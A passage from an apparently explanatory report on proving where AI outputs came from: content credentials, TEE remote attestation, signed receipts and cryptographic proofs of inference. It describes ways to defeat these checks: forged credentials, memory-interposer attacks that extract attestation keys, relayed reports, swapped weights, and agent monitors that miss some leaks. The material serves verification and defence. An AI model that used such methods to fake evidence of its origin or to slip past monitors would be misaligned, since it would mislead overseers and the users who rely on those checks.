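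He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The camera's signature was genuine, but the assertion it covered was false because the camera had never photographed the scene. He did this without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key.

Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the camera. Genuine photographs lost their credentials along with the forged ones. Cameras that stayed offline could keep signing, because a camera lost its certificate only when it next synchronized with Nikon's service. An AI provider would face a similar choice if users found a way to get its software to sign outside files.

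Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation itself to November. More than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on an AI image from the camera as valid, while a second conforming validator reported the same signature as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes revocation checks optional, partly for privacy reasons, and PetaPixel found that the available tools skip them by default. Horshack's images failed when he switched the check on.

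### Dates and expiry

The signing software can use a time-stamp authority to show later that a signature was made before its certificate expired. The authority is an independent service that signs a digest of the claim signature together with the current time. If a device was offline when it signed, the time stamp can be added later in another manifest.

The time stamp is optional, and credentials can fail sooner than their users expect. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State whose credential validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

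Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced time stamps without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to them. An honest time-stamping authority stamps only the present time, so a replacement should make a signature look newer, not older. That could still mislead someone checking whether CareLine answered before or after its certifier withdrew approval. The signature covers the creation time in the actions assertion, but the reader has only the signer's word for that time.

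The researchers conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but object to how the parts fit together. Some of the attacks depend on which validator is used. A hospital could use one that always checks for revocation, but a member of an online group will probably use whatever her browser or platform offers. Version 2.3 of C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

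### What AI providers sign

Anthropic attaches credentials to PNG, JPEG and other supported files that Claude generates. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and the older Haiku 4.5 among the covered models. Anyone can check a file with a free tool. Claude's ordinary written replies have a statistical watermark instead of a signed credential. If the member had asked Claude for the chart, he would have received a signed file, but the paragraph about the two medicines would have been unsigned.

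OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would add C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3 and videos from Sora. The announcements did not cover ChatGPT's written answers.

Anthropic says its own mark signals only that Claude processed a file. People use Claude to translate documents or convert them between formats, so a chart that a doctor drew herself could carry Claude's credential. The content may also have changed after Claude processed it, although editing the signed file would break the hard binding.

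### The exact claim

Suppose the reader checks CareLine's original chart with a validator that looks for revoked certificates, and every check succeeds. She can then conclude the following:

*Someone with access to a private key that a listed authority certified as the provider's signed these assertions, and the image has the same bytes, outside any excluded ranges, as the one they describe.*

If the credential has a time stamp from an authority she accepts, she also knows the signature existed by that date. This covers the integrity claim from signing onwards. For the origin claim, she has only the provider's signed statement, even if the manifest includes w and c. That is better evidence than the line above the post, because the provider would find it hard to deny the statement later, but she still has no independent evidence that the named model drew the chart.

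## How does remote attestation tie a response to code and weights on a server?

Even with a valid credential, the reader had only the provider's word for which model drew the chart. Remote attestation adds evidence from the server's hardware. The provider runs CareLine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the processor signs a report on the software that started there, using a key the provider doesn't hold. This report alone doesn't show that the paragraph of text the member of the blood pressure group has came from that server. Linking the text to the server takes several more steps, and a provider can leave out any of them.

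### From start-up to a signed report

Suppose CareLine runs on a server whose Intel processor supports TDX, a feature that keeps a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the server's operator can't access. The attestation chain begins when that virtual machine starts.

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and stores the digest in a register that software inside the machine can't overwrite.
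2. Each stage of the start-up hashes the next one, first the operating system's kernel and later the application, and adds the digest to further registers. Software can't set these registers to a chosen value. The processor replaces the old value v with H(v ‖ d), where d is the new digest, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
3. The client sends a nonce. The server returns the register values and the nonce, signed with a key that traces back to Intel.
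4. The client's software checks the signature against Intel's root key, checks the nonce, and compares the register values with the ones published for CareLine's software.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

σ = Sign(H(code), n)

where n is the nonce and the hardware protects the signing key.

If the values match, the server started the published software, but that software may still behave badly. To check, someone has to read the source code, build it and get the same digest. Otherwise the published value is just a number that the provider chose. Tsyrulnikov adds that the client should reject a machine that is in debug mode or whose firmware is out of date or revoked. The client should also check the right registers. On TDX, the application's digests are often in the later registers, so a client that checks only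 the first few may learn which platform started but not which application.

### The graphics processor's own report

The virtual machine handles the requests, but nearly all of a large model's arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which the Intel report doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has a confidential mode, with protected memory and a separate report signed under NVIDIA's own chain of certificates. *KNOX* describes a set-up in which the hardware also protects data passing between the CPU and the GPU.

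Two genuine reports could still come from unrelated machines. A dishonest provider could show one from a virtual machine running the expected code and another from a confidential GPU elsewhere, while an unprotected GPU on a third machine produced the answers.

*KNOX* links the reports inside the virtual machine. Software there collects the GPU's evidence and includes it in the statement it signs about each response, along with a digest of the weights, the input and the output. The Intel report covers the signing key. A verifier who follows both certificate chains can conclude that the response came from a virtual machine paired with that GPU. This holds only if the measured software took the evidence from the GPU it actually uses, so somebody also has to read that part of the source code.

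A server with an H100 can issue receipts in the AIR format, but they cover only the CPU side. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting them as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. The provider has to supply the GPU's report separately.

### Weights that arrive after start-up

The start-up measurement also does not cover the weights. The server program reads them from disk after the virtual machine has started, so the registers can hold the same values whether the disk contains the certified model or a cheaper one.

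Anything else that the software sets up late has the same problem. In *KNOX*, for example, the software installs new limits for each request on what an AI agent may ask the operating system to do, but the hardware report doesn't directly show that it did so. The paper suggests adding the limits to a register as they take effect and leaves this to future work.

In February 2026, Tinfoil described Modelwrap, a solution for weights. Tinfoil sells the service, and the description and performance figures come from the company itself. However, the tool is open source, and outsiders can repeat the first step for any public model.

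In that step, Modelwrap downloads a specific version of the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It checks the files and arranges them the same way each time into a read-only disk image. It then computes a single digest over the image, called the root hash, which is the public commitment. Anyone who runs Modelwrap on the same version should get the same root hash.

The second step binds this commitment to the server. When the virtual machine starts, the kernel receives the root hash on its command line, a short list of start-up settings. The processor's measurement includes the command line, so the root hash affects the register values before the server has read any weights. The measured system also uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks each block of the disk as a program reads it. If a block doesn't match the root hash, the program gets an error instead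 of data. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files.

In the third step, the client's software fetches the hardware report and checks that its root hash matches the published one or one the client computed independently. If it matches, the client knows that the server was set up so that it could read only the weights with that root hash. If CareLine's weights are private, the certifier could run Modelwrap on its own copy and enter the root hash in the certificate as w.

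Tinfoil uses dm-verity to check every block of the weight files as it is read. Checking a signature on the files before loading them would be simpler, but Tinfoil rejects that design because it assumes that the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among virtual machines, may be malicious and could swap the files between the check and the loading.

dm-verity adds overhead mostly during preparation and loading. The extra hashes increase the size of the image by about 0.8%. Building the image for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and the provider does this once per version. Loading from a fast drive takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further checks, so the model runs at full speed.

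From then on, the evidence depends on the GPU's protected memory and on what the server program does with the weights. Tsyrulnikov points out that a program may quantize or otherwise transform a model after loading it, so the running model differs numerically from the files used to compute the digest. A certifier would have to check the measured program and its settings for such transformations.

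### A checked connection and a record that others can check

All of this convinces the client's software while it is connected to the server. The virtual machine can create the key for the encrypted connection itself and tie the public half to the hardware report, so that the client can check that it is talking to the measured machine and not to something in front of it. The member who asked about ibuprofen then has good evidence about what answered him. The hardware report doesn't cover the answer itself, though, so when the session ends he has nothing that would convince the other members of the group.

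To issue receipts, the virtual machine creates a second key pair and uses it only to sign records of responses. Intel's report has a free 64-byte field. In Tsyrulnikov's construction for TDX, this field holds a digest of the connection key, the signing key, a nonce and a few other values. On Amazon's Nitro system, the public signing key can go into the report directly. Anyone who has the report, and for TDX the values behind the digest, can tell which signing key belonged to the measured software and check every receipt made with it.

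If CareLine worked this way, the client would post the exact text with the receipt, the hardware report and the certificates. The report must accompany the receipt because an AIR receipt, usually under a kilobyte, contains only the report's digest. A later reader's software would hash the text, compare the result with the receipt, check the receipt's signature, find the signing key in the hardware report, and compare the report's registers with values that a reviewer or certifier had published.

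If everything matches, the reader knows that a key belonging to software with that measurement signed a record containing the digest of this text. Tsyrulnikov notes that the two digests in the receipt don't prove that the response is the model's output for that request. The signing software could hash any two texts. The reader can rule that out only because someone has examined the software and found that it signs what the model produced.

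The machine usually gets its hardware report once, at start-up, and may then sign many receipts, so the report is little help in dating a particular answer. Before a checker claims that a response came from a TEE, Tsyrulnikov requires it to rule out replayed receipts by supplying a nonce or keeping a list of receipts it has already seen. These rules suit a hospital that wants a live answer, but someone who finds an old post still needs a reliable date for it.

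### The fields of an AIR receipt

The current version of Tsyrulnikov's draft dates from July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Tsyrulnikov, who works at a company called Cyntrisec, submitted it as sole author to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, not a standard, and is intended only for informational status. It defines 16 required fields and two optional ones.

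| Field | Content | How a reader can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| iss, model_id, model_version, policy_version | Names and labels chosen by the operator | She can't, beyond comparing them with names she expects |
| iat | Time when the response was finished | She can't; it comes from the software's clock |
| cti, sequence_number | A unique identifier; a counter that restarts with the software | She can't |
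| eat_profile | The address of the format's definition | It must equal a fixed value |
| model_hash, model_hash_scheme (optional) | Digest of the model files; how to compute it | Compare with the certifier's value |
| request_hash, response_hash | Digests of the request and the response | Recompute them from the texts |
| eat_nonce (optional) | The checking party's nonce | Only the party that chose it can |
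| attestation_doc_hash | Digest of the hardware report | Hash the report |
| enclave_measurements | A copy of the register values | Compare with the hardware report |
| execution_time_ms, memory_peak_mb | Running time and memory use | She can't |
| security_mode | "Production" or "evaluation" | She can't |

The last field is a system's signed statement about itself, so it proves little. If a test system correctly marks its receipts "evaluation", checkers will reject them, which is useful. But a system can also falsely write "production", so the draft has checkers give that value no weight. For the same reason, the IETF group that works on attestation had earlier removed a similar field in which a device rated its own security.

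A reader can compare the digest of the model files with the certificate, but according to the draft, the digest alone doesn't prove that the server loaded those files. The software could record the right digest and load different ones. A mechanism such as Modelwrap would address this by making the hardware report also commit the server to the weights.

Checking software can verify only the receipt's signature and format, or it can also verify the hardware report. Either result might appear to a reader as a green tick. The draft requires the software to state which check it performed and forbids anyone from presenting the shorter check as evidence that a TEE was involved.

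### Where the system prompt and the filters go

None of these fields is reserved for the system prompt or a filter. The policy_version field is only a label, such as "policy-2026.02". The request digest may cover the system prompt, since the draft leaves it to the software whether the prompt counts as part of the request. Tsyrulnikov lists separate digests for the user's input, the system prompt, retrieved text and tool results as candidates for a later version. A reader could confirm those digests only with the texts themselves or, for a secret prompt, with a commitment to a prompt that a certifier had read.

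Alternatively, the provider can build the prompt or filter into the software that the hardware measures, so that any change to it changes the register values. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this approach for filters, which it calls guardrails. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. After the hardware measures the wrapper, the wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which can be any model with its instructions and tools. All the agent's inputs and outputs then pass through the wrapper.

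For each request x and response r, the wrapper obtains a new hardware report that contains

d = H(x, r)

The user compares the measurement in the report with that of the open-source wrapper and recomputes d from the request and response. The hardware report also serves as the receipt, and a later reader can check it too if the client posts it with both texts. Producing a new report for every reply can be fast. On the Intel machine in *KNOX*, the hardware took about four milliseconds per report, not counting the guardrail's own running time.

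The evidence is about the guardrail and gives very little information about which model wrote the response. The agent is a secret input that the measurement doesn't cover, so CareLine's provider could swap the certified model for another and every report would still pass. A reader would learn only that the answer about ibuprofen went through a known filter. She couldn't infer that the answer was safe, since a filter can run exactly as published and still miss a dangerous omission. The design also allows a shorter digest, H(r), for cases where the request doesn't matter, but such cases are rare in medicine.

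### Chaining the evidence when several models are involved

A response may pass through more than one model before anyone reads it. Duddu and He deal with this in a system that lets several parties put questions to a model about private documents. The TEE first signs a statement about the weights, σ_M, and one about the private inputs, σ_in. When the model has answered, the TEE signs

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), n)

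where π is the system prompt and y the output. Since this statement includes the two earlier ones, nobody can replace the model or an input without invalidating it. A second model, the monitor, then judges whether y reveals anything private. If it does, a third model rewrites the answer. Each of them gets its own signed statement, which refers back to σ_inf.

Suppose the third model removed a patient's name from CareLine's answer. The reader would no longer see exactly what the certified model produced, so the integrity claim as stated would be false. But the chain would show that an identified program had made the change inside the TEE. The reader couldn't recompute the digest in σ_inf without the withheld original, so she would have to rely on the measured software for this step. Duddu and He write that the digests of private inputs reveal nothing about their content, but for short inputs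 this is true only if the software adds a salt.

The tests used an Intel TDX machine with one H100 and models of seven to nine billion parameters. Hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up. In the question-answering task, producing hardware reports and the digests behind them added between 0.07% and 0.13% to the running time. Using a signing key that the hardware certified once reduced this to between 0.003% and 0.005%. Filtering added much more time. An answer took two or three seconds, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. The monitor caught between 75% and 98% of the leaks, depending on the model and the task, and its verdicts carried valid signatures even when they were wrong.

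These percentages exclude the overhead of running in a TEE, which was below 7% in benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. Schnabl and colleagues expected a much larger increase, with tokens costing five times as much on secure graphics processors, but their figure measures price rather than running time.

*KNOX*, which shares two authors with this system, has a different purpose. It is meant for regulators who want to test an AI agent before its release, and an agent may take dozens of actions on one request. A planning model first derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request, and the TEE signs that list. A monitoring program compares every proposed action with the list and blocks those that don't fit. It records each event i, whether allowed or blocked, in a chain

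c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ m_i)

in which m_i is the digest of the event. Deleting, changing or reordering an event changes the final value. Anyone could compute a consistent chain for an invented run, so the hardware signs the final value, together with a digest of how the events branch. One hardware report therefore covers the whole run, and several regulators can check it independently. The added cost stayed below 1% in every test.

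Some decisions require judgment, such as whether sending a patient's results to an insurer breaks privacy law, and *KNOX* relies on another language model to make them. This model blocked every unlawful disclosure with two of the three agents tested, but only 81.8% with the third.

For checking a paragraph posted in a public group, Duddu and He's design is clearly better than the one in *KNOX*. To check a run in *KNOX*, a reader needs the complete record, which may contain requests and tool calls that the client would rather not post. Duddu and He's design can cover a batch of answers with one hardware report by combining them in a Merkle tree, as Modelwrap does with blocks of weights. With four answers in the batch, a reader needs her own answer and two digests to confirm that the report covers it, and she doesn't see the other three.

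### What providers run today

The hardware for remote attestation is easy to rent. Duddu and He name Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services among the suppliers. Services built on this hardware mostly aim to keep users' prompts private and model weights secret. The client, or the provider's own systems, can check the attestation before sending data, but a third party doesn't usually get evidence of where a text came from.

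Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a summary of a report written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a design meant to keep model weights secure and users' data private. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so the design puts a small trusted program, the loader, in front of the chip. The loader decrypts the weights and requests, sends them to the chip, and encrypts the results. The rest of the server handles only encrypted data. The loader accepts only programs signed by an Anthropic server, which requires several engineers to review a program before it is signed.

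A security chip measures each stage of the loader's start-up and reports a digest. A keyserver checks this digest and releases the decryption keys only if the loader passes the check. A successful check therefore gives access to data but does not produce a document that a user could show to somebody else. The summary also does not cover the server that receives prompts and handles most of the logic of a request, where much of the configuration would probably be found.

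Anthropic called this early research and said it was too soon to predict which features might follow. For now, it would rely on the companies that run its data centers to protect against physical attacks and a malicious hypervisor. Two of the extensions it mentions would move the design closer to certification. Other organizations might validate the trusted code and run their own keyservers, and the loader might run only models signed by a safety classifier.

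A service that already works like this, or like Tinfoil's, has most of what it needs to issue receipts. It would have to create a signing key inside the TEE, include the public key in the hardware report, and sign each response, which takes very little extra work. The operator might still hesitate, because anyone who obtains the receipt, the text and the hardware report can show others what the service told a patient. A company that sells privacy may prefer to sign a reply only when the client requests a signature.

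## Which assumptions behind hardware attestation have failed?

Suppose CareLine's provider does sign its replies, and the member posts one with its receipt and hardware report. A reader who accepts them relies on five assumptions:

- The chip's signing keys are still secret. Anyone who holds one can sign a report about software that never ran.
- The isolation holds, so the server's operator can't read or change protected memory.
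- The firmware is current and has no known holes.
- The measured code does what its reviewers believe, and nothing outside the measurement can change its behavior.
- The report comes from the machine that the client was connected to.

Since the start of 2025, researchers have published failures of all five.

### Three attacks on server memory

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory chips. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address gives the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the traffic may recognize repeated values and work out a secret from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the deterministic scheme a step back from Intel's earlier design for PCs. Intel made the change to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

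Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploit this weakness. Each uses an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to redirect protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the interposer costs under 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack works on DDR4 servers against both AMD's SEV-SNP, the counterpart of Intel's TDX, and Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives free read and write access to SGX memory and can be used against attestation keys, which would allow false reports.

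WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek quotes the team as saying it extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine in "fully trusted status". According to SC Media, the team used second-hand electronics and needed less than 45 minutes. The attack was specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory.

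TEE.fail extends WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment, while earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but a provider already has that on its own servers. The researchers attacked a fully updated fifth-generation Xeon and extracted the key that certifies the machine's reports. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports for software running without any protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

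One of the researchers' test applications was a front end for a language model, similar to CareLine. It passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran outside any TEE, because the researchers could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. *KNOX* links the CPU and GPU reports through measured software on the CPU side, so a forged CPU report would defeat that link too. The team said they could return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process" (The Hacker News, 2025).

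On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. A separate security processor on the chip signs AMD's hardware reports with a different key, but a provider's receipt key is an ordinary signing key inside the virtual machine. A provider that could extract it the same way could sign any text as CareLine's answer and attach a genuine hardware report.

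### The party with access to the machine

A hospital that rents a cloud server mainly wants protection from hackers and other customers. The cloud company guards the building, so the hospital has little reason to worry about an attack that requires opening the server. The reader of the blood pressure post is asking whether the provider itself is honest, and the provider may own the building. The provider also has a motive to cheat, since $1,000 is little compared with what it would save by serving thousands of patients with a smaller model.

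Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services. Chip makers design server TEEs for data centers whose operators provide the physical security, but these services use TEEs to avoid trusting operators. The hardware report doesn't reveal the problem because, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), remote attestation confirms that a connection ends in a TEE on a genuine platform but gives no details about the environment where the machine operates.

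### What the chip makers exclude

Intel says that WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all fall outside the protection it offers, and cites a 2021 publication in which it had already said so. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommends a memory-integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against the kind of address redirection Battering RAM uses, but not as a remedy for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. A machine vulnerable to TEE.fail can therefore still count as fully up to date.

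AMD also considers these attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues. SC Media reports that neither company plans to release mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the traffic from someone with a device on the memory bus.

TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into an NVIDIA chip, but the H100 also has physical weaknesses. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that runs language models in TEEs, notes that the GPU's memory is unencrypted, as is NVLink, which carries data between GPUs when a model is spread over several of them. To protect the data, Meta relies on the chip's packaging, the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping NVLink. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell platform supports NVLink encryption.

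### Failures in firmware and measured code

Other failures can be exploited without soldering, and most have fixes. In February 2025 Google found a weak hash in the way AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. Clients are protected from old firmware only if they check its version properly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta's client originally accepted the patch level written in the hardware report, where compromised firmware could enter a newer one. Meta now takes the patch level from AMD's signed certificate.

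The auditors found 28 issues before launch, eight of them high-severity. In one, the software read a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used that file to make the system load extra code without changing the hardware report. In another, the measurement left out the tables that describe the server's hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have used false tables to reach protected memory. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) records a similar flaw in Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems.

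Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational, and it explained why.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose the member's software sends CareLine a fresh nonce and asks for a hardware report. A dishonest gateway between them passes the nonce to a real TEE and returns the genuine report to the member's software. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, but the member's connection ends at the gateway, where an uncertified model can write the answer.

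The TEE ties its connection key to the attestation report. A gateway can copy the report, but it can't complete the connection without the matching private key. Engineers call this attested TLS, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

The protection lasts only as long as the private key stays inside the TEE. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analyzed seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake, the opening exchange where the two sides agree on keys. They used ProVerif, a program that formally checks security protocols, and assumed that the TEE's connection key could leak. All seven methods failed because an attacker with the leaked key could get a client to accept a report from another machine.

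The finding led to a vulnerability notice in March 2026 for Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July. Privasys, another supplier, published one in September and moved to a different design the next day. In August, Cocos AI also disclosed a simpler fault in its software, which could accept a report with an empty binding field on AMD machines.

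At first, the reports from Meta's service contained no fresh value, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could reuse the stolen report and keys indefinitely. Meta prevented this by adding a random value from the client's side of the handshake, but using that value is one of the seven methods that failed against relaying. Sardar and colleagues list a later Meta specification under another of the seven, and in September 2026 they still considered the service vulnerable.

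Their document is an individual internet draft, not an IETF position, although the paper it is based on passed peer review. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the result but argues that only one binding method needs replacing. Anjuna sells a product that it says avoids the flaw.

Sardar and colleagues favor a replacement that sets up the encrypted connection first and then requests the report. The report must include a value derived from that session's shared secret. A gateway in the middle has separate sessions with the client and the TEE, each with its own secret, so a report made for one session isn't valid for the other. Trail of Bits recommends the same approach. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes the formal analysis of this proposal as still under way.

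Researchers disagree about how likely such a leak is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) assumes that a well-designed key leaves the TEE only through a physical attack, so keeping machines in guarded buildings would also stop relaying. But Sardar and colleagues describe how a key could be weak from the start. Some Zen 5 processors could return poorly random numbers while reporting success, and software using them might generate a guessable key. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that this exposed any particular service, but it makes Sakurai's assumption look optimistic.

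A later reader doesn't connect to CareLine, so relaying doesn't mislead her directly. But her receipt has the same weakness, because the hardware report shows which signing key the measured software presented but can't show that nobody else has a copy.

### Lists of known machines

Nobody can patch the memory encryption in existing chips, so most proposed remedies try to establish where a machine is located. Each processor has a unique identity that appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate. An organization can sign a statement that it holds the chip with that identity, and a checker can compare the identity in the statement with the one in the report or certificate. Sakurai's survey covers the main schemes.

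| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Coverage and cost |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD and Arm; adds about 5 milliseconds |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security module | A module report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
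| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that votes on each machine | Costly checks, such as witnesses on site |

TEE Anchor is Sakurai's own design, and its Arm results come from an emulator because no production hardware existed yet. It can expose even a report forged with a stolen key, because the key remains tied to the chip it came from. If the provider extracts a key from a server in its own office, the report will carry the identity of a chip that no cloud company has listed.

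This helps the reader only if the organization vouching for the machines is independent of the provider. If CareLine's provider lists its own servers, she learns who has the machines but has no new reason to trust the provider. If the provider rents machines in another company's building, that company would also have to take part in the fraud. Sakurai's guarantee doesn't cover insiders at that company or chips that someone tampered with before delivery. The reader also needs a trustworthy copy of the list, and Sardar and colleagues raise how to get one as an open question.

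Such lists make revocation quicker, because the organization can withdraw a machine without waiting for the chip maker. But somebody has to discover that a key was stolen first, and a provider that extracted the key from its own server won't report it.

### Three kinds of provider

A careless provider might load last month's weights or run the wrong software version, but it isn't trying to defeat the check. If the report also commits the server to its weights, as with Modelwrap, a valid report is good evidence that the certified model was in place. The main remaining risk is a mistake in something the hardware didn't measure, such as a prompt in a separate file.

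A dishonest provider that rents its servers controls the software but can't open the machine. To fake an answer, it needs a flaw in the firmware, in the measured code or in the protection of the keys. A valid report still supports the origin claim against such a provider if the firmware version comes from the maker's certificate, independent reviewers have examined the code and everything it loads, and the cloud company confirms that it holds the chip. The reader must also trust the cloud company not to help the provider cheat.

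A valid report by itself is weak evidence if the provider keeps the machine on its own premises and is willing to attack it. On an affected Intel processor, the report shows only that someone used a key from a genuine chip. On AMD, the report may be real while the receipt is forged. The phrase "laboratory resources" overstates what the attack requires, since Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Without an independent custodian, the reader has to rely on the provider's honesty, as she did with the content credential on the chart.

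## How can a mathematical proof bind an output to committed weights?

The reliability of a proof of inference doesn't depend on who owns the machine. Even if CareLine's provider opened its server and read every secret in it, a response that didn't come from the committed weights would still fail the check. These methods, which Thaler (2023) dates to the 1980s in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, let an untrusted party run a computation and guarantee to others that it did so correctly.

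### The relation

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The provider publishes a commitment w to its weights and the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. For a request x, it returns the response y and a proof. The reader's software accepts if the proof establishes the following relation:

*There exist weights W that match the commitment w and make the published architecture produce y on input x.*

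The architecture, w, x and y are public. The weights stay secret, and the intermediate results of the computation can too. Cryptographers call the secret part the witness.

Proving only that some matching weights exist would mean little, because a commitment is far shorter than the weights and many other sets of numbers may match it, even though nobody can find them. Song requires a stronger property called knowledge soundness, under which a provider can produce an accepted proof only if it holds the data that the proof is about.

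### Checking a product without repeating it

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where each inner bracket is a row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check that uses a random list of numbers, here r = (1, 2).

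1. Multiply B by r. The result is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23).
2. Multiply A by that result, which gives (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The last two results agree, so the check succeeds. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the third step would have given (65, 143) and exposed the error.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers, while the check takes 3n². When n is 5,120, the width of one model that Solberg tests, the check needs about 1,700 times fewer multiplications.

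A wrong C can still pass by luck. In the example, the third step multiplies the provider's error by the second number in r, so the check misses the error only if that number is zero. Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only remainders, and draw each number in r from the p possible values. The chance of missing any wrong C is then at most 1/p. Solberg's prime, 2,130,706,433, would make that chance about one in two billion, but Solberg makes it much smaller by drawing the random numbers from a larger number system with about 2 to the power 124 elements.

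The provider must fix C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the top row of C from (19, 22) to (21, 21), because 21 + 42 is also 63.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' check still requires the reader to have all three matrices, and she doesn't have B if it contains CareLine's weights. The sumcheck protocol reduces what she needs to a few numbers. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, it replaces adding up a polynomial's values at many inputs with finding its value at one random input.

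The entry 22 in C comes from the top row of A and the right-hand column of B, as 1 × 6 + 2 × 8. Suppose 6 and 8 are weights. The line a(t) = 1 + t passes through 1 and 2 at t = 0 and t = 1, and the line b(t) = 6 + 2t passes through 6 and 8. Let g(t) be the product of the two lines. The provider claims that g(0) + g(1) = 22.

1. The provider sends g(t) = 6 + 8t + 2t².
2. The reader's software checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 16 = 22.
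3. It picks a random t, say 3, and computes g(3) = 48.
4. It checks that a(3) × b(3) is also 48. Since a(3) = 4 and b(3) = 12, it is.

A provider that claimed 23 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 9t + 2t². This passes the second step, because 6 + 17 = 23, but at t = 3 it gives 51. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 can agree at no more than two values of t, so the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/p. In general, this probability is at most the polynomial's degree divided by the number of values available for each random choice, a bound that Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* gives as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

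A longer sum takes more rounds. The software numbers the terms in binary and uses one variable for each digit. Each round replaces one of these variables with a random number, which halves the remaining terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. To check a whole matrix at once, the software starts from a random combination of all its entries.

At the end, the reader needs b(3) = 12, a single mixture of the weights, not the weights themselves. She can't rely on the provider to report that value correctly.

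### A commitment that can answer questions

A polynomial commitment lets the provider prove a claim such as b(3) = 12 against a short published value. An ordinary digest of the weights would not help the verifier, because she would need the complete file to recompute it.
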